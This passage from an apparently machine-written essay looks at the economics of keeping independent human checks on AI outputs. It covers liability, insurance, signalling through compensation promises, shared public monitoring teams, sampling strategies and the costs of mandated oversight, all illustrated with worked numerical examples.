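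Liability instead makes a check worth paying for. In the earlier example, a failure cost a firm $500 million and outsiders another $1 billion. The firm would keep inspectors who cost $3 million a year only if it bore at least $750 million of that $1.5 billion. If courts made it compensate the outsiders in full, the inspectors would be worth $6 million a year to it, and it would keep them without a regulator's order. It would also want them to form their own judgements, because inspectors who copied the AI would save it nothing.

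This incentive can fail when fault is hard to prove. If outsiders could prove the firm's fault only one time in five, the firm would expect to pay them $200 million of their $1 billion loss. With the firm's own loss, the total is $700 million, so the inspectors are worth $2.8 million to the firm, and it drops them. Courts could in principle restore the incentive by awarding five times the loss in the cases that succeed, but a firm with assets of $100 million can't pay even the original $1 billion. Contracts can also weaken liability. If the outsiders are customers who have agreed to limit their total claims to $100 million, the inspectors are worth only $2.4 million to the firm.

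Dodd-Frank tried to make rating agencies liable for failing to seek independent facts. Under section 933(b), investors can sue an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security reasonably, or to verify the facts it relied on with competent sources independent of the seller. The law lets agencies verify facts by sampling. This provision comes close to imposing liability for having no second source, but Guo questions in *Credit Rating Agency Reform* whether it has had any effect.

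Penalties for missed failures can also distort the judgement they are meant to improve. A rating agency risks legal trouble if it gives a high rating to a bond that defaults, but seldom if it is too pessimistic about one that doesn't. CFA Institute's *Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) summarises research that found lower ratings and more false warnings after the Act. The institute's reviewer concluded that investors should build up their own research. The effect may not be general, since a 2018 Brookings Institution paper found no evidence that S&P's ratings of American states had become less accurate. An inspector who is liable only for missed failures has a similar reason to raise an alarm about everything.

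Insurance can weaken the incentive further, because the insurer pays for the failure. But an insurer with many clients has its own reason to send inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has combined inspection with insurance since 1866. If 1,000 clients each have a 1 per cent annual chance of failure, their insurer can expect ten failures a year, while a single client may wait a century for one. The insurer will therefore soon learn which precautions work, and can offer a lower premium to clients who keep an effective check.

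This works less well if all 1,000 clients use the same AI, because the insurer may go decades without a claim and then receive 1,000 at once. Insurers may prefer to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording from the data company Verisk for excluding generative AI from general liability cover. A client without cover bears more of the loss, up to the point of bankruptcy, but no insurer checks its precautions any more.

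### Liability as a sign of retained skill

A client usually can't tell from an AI-assisted report whether anyone at the firm could have caught a mistake in it. Bauer models how a firm's promise to pay for mistakes might reveal this. Skilled people correct more of the AI's mistakes, so a firm that has kept them can make such a promise more cheaply than one that hasn't.

Suppose an AI fails on one job in ten, each uncorrected failure costs the client €100,000, and clients can prove half of these failures. A firm that promises full compensation would expect to pay €1,000 per job if its staff rescue 80 per cent of failed jobs, and €4,000 if they rescue only 20 per cent. If clients will pay an extra €2,000 per job for the promise, only the firm with the more skilled staff gains by making it, so clients can infer that a firm that makes it has kept those staff.

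The signal stops working if failures are too hard to prove. If clients can prove only one failure in ten, the two firms expect to pay €200 and €800, so both will make the promise and clients learn nothing from it. A €20,000 cap on compensation has the same effect, as does a shared indemnity fund that charges every member the same. Britain's National Health Service has such a scheme for clinical negligence, and Bauer treats hospitals in it as unable to signal their skill through liability.

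Bauer applies the model to five occupations under various legal systems, using published evidence on AI errors, enforcement costs and loss of skill. A promise can make up for weak proof only if the damages exceed the loss, and English and American courts limit such damages to different degrees. Across ten cases that pair an occupation with either Britain or American business contracts, the client can expect to recover the full loss in only two, British software development and British auditing. In British radiology, English law might permit large enough damages, but the provider's assets run out first, so the client can expect to recover €14,000 of a €15,000 loss.

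These results come from a calibrated model, not from observing firms. For example, the figure for how far English courts allow damages to exceed the loss is the middle of a wide range, and Bauer says the exercise doesn't estimate the effects of any law. The paper discloses that Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy and has written a book for practitioners on related work. The reasoning is still useful because it identifies a fairly cheap way for firms to make failures easier to prove and promises more informative, which is to keep logs of who judged what, and when.

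### When customers pay for a human check

Customers might also pay for human checks without any promise of compensation, as they have in the past. The economist George Benston reported that 82 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had audited accounts in 1926, several years before federal law required audits.

A second source is worth more to customers who have more to lose. Suppose an AI survey has a 0.5 per cent chance of missing a serious fault in a building, and a human surveyor would notice 40 per cent of the faults it missed. The surveyor is then worth $200 to a lender who could lose $100,000 on a house, and $20,000 to one who could lose $10 million on an office tower. Customers may therefore keep hiring human surveyors for towers but not for houses, and the surveyors may then know little about houses.

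Customers also have to be able to tell what they are buying. Bauer cites research by Galdin and Silbert on an online labour market, where written applications became much less informative after large language models arrived. The link between the quality of an application and the worker's chance of being considered weakened by about two-thirds. In their simulation of a market without that signal, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. A firm that employs real inspectors could similarly lose business to one that generates convincing inspection reports.

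A label such as "human-checked" wouldn't solve this, because it could describe someone who only glanced at a screen. A buyer would learn more from a judgement the inspector recorded before seeing the AI's, or from the share of planted errors the inspector caught. Even sophisticated buyers can pay for the wrong thing. Griffin and colleagues found that investors paid a premium for securities with two ratings, although those securities later defaulted more often. The New York trading floor is a more hopeful case, since clients can talk to the broker they are paying.

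### When a shared public channel is better

Some facts are the same for everyone. If 100 insurers each spend $3 million on people to watch the same rivers, they spend $300 million to learn the same things. One public team would cost $30 million, or $300,000 per insurer. But if that team notices only 40 per cent of the AI's failures, all 100 insurers miss the same 60 per cent.

A few shared teams would do much better than one. Three teams that judged independently would cost $90 million and notice 78 per cent of failures, and five would cost $150 million and notice 92 per cent. Sharing teams only makes sense for facts that many organisations need. A public team that watches a river can serve every insurer, but one that interviews a mortgage applicant helps mainly the lender making that loan.

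Public money protects a channel from competitors, but not from budget cuts or from politicians who dislike what it reports. The ageing American radio beacons are an example of the effect of budget cuts. Staff at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics record prices in shops across the country, but in 2025 the bureau stopped collecting them in three cities because it lacked resources. That August President Trump dismissed the bureau's head after a weak jobs report. Few of the businesses that use the bureau's figures could afford to collect their own.

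A levy on users would make the channel less dependent on annual budgets. In the earlier example, rereading every loan in a $1 billion security cost 0.1 per cent of its value. A levy of that size could pay for reviewers whom neither the lender nor the bank had chosen. Section 939F of Dodd-Frank proposed a similar arrangement for ratings, in which a public body would assign agencies to securities so that no agency could win business by being lenient. The SEC's staff studied the proposal in 2012, but the SEC never set up the body. Mollengarden attributes this to inertia in the industry and the bureaucracy.

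### Checking only some cases

A human-run channel can also survive by becoming cheaper. If an AI gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, a person who recognises every error they see has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in 60 random checks. If the person recognises only 40 per cent of errors, each check has a 2 per cent chance of exposing one, so they need about 149 checks for the same chance of finding an error.

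| AI's error rate | Checks needed if the person recognises every error | Checks needed if the person recognises 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 149 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 750 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 7,500 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many cases the AI handles. At $200 a check, an insurer with a million claims could run 149 checks for just under $30,000, so a rival would gain almost nothing by skipping them.

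If everyone knows that the AI makes some errors, finding one adds little. Checking a sample of cases is more useful for detecting a change in the error rate. Suppose the AI normally errs in 1 per cent of cases, a faulty update raises this to 10 per cent, and the checkers recognise every error. An organisation that checks 60 cases a week and investigates whenever it finds three or more errors has a 95 per cent chance of noticing the change in the first week, and only a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in a normal week.

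Random checks are almost useless against a single rare failure. If a forger slips one false report among 10,000, a random sample of 149 has a 1.5 per cent chance of including it. A checker who recognises 40 per cent of errors would therefore catch the forgery about 0.6 per cent of the time. Checking all 10,000 reports would raise this only to 40 per cent.

For such failures, it makes more sense to concentrate human checks on the decisions where an error would do the most damage. If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a person notices 40 per cent of its errors, a $1,000 check is worth paying for when $10 million is at stake, but not when only $10,000 is. The organisation should pick the high-stakes cases by something the AI doesn't control, such as the size of a loan. Otherwise, if the AI wrongly classed a case as routine, the person who might have noticed the error would never see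 it. The Swedish breast-screening trial had this weakness, because the AI's risk score determined which scans a second radiologist read.

An agency could also rotate its inspections. If it had ten districts, it could send inspectors to one district a month to assess everything there without the AI. They would find a lasting fault in one district after five or six months on average, but they would have a nine in ten chance of missing a fault that lasted only a month. The inspectors would also keep practising the whole job, which spot checks may not allow. An intruder who knew the timetable could avoid them, so the agency should shuffle the order in each cycle. It would still visit every district each cycle, but some might wait up to 19 months between visits.

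### The case against mandates

A mandate forces every firm to pay, including those for which the check isn't worth the money. If the chance of a serious failure is 0.1 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent, the inspectors, who cost $3 million a year, prevent only $600,000 of expected harm, including harm to outsiders. A rule that made 100 such firms employ them would waste $240 million a year. Regulators rarely know which probability is right, and a rule may be difficult to repeal once people's jobs depend on it.

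A mandate can also suit large firms, because the same cost is much harder for their smaller rivals to bear. It also benefits the suppliers of the check. In 1995, when many regulations still required ratings, Thomas McGuire of Moody's complained that issuers were paying for "a license from a government" rather than for credibility with investors. A supplier with guaranteed customers has less reason to be right, so a mandate can keep a channel in business while making its judgements less reliable.

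Some mandates would make decisions worse. Suppose face-recognition software produces 10,000 matches, 9,900 of them correct, and each of two verifiers catches 70 per cent of false matches but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones. Requiring both to confirm each match would stop 91 of the 100 false ones but also reject about 965 true ones. That might be a good trade for a shop that would otherwise accuse innocent customers of theft, but a terrible one in a search for missing children.

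In a 2023 study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm. A rule that gave every judge the final word would therefore preserve some valuable judgement and a lot of bad judgement.

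These judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation, so the study provides little evidence about people who judge before seeing it. The finding is still a good reason not to give a weaker source an automatic veto. A mandate could instead require the organisation to record the disagreement and look for new facts before acting, if there is time. For example, the stadium's staff could ask a visitor for identification before deciding whether to believe the software or the verifiers.
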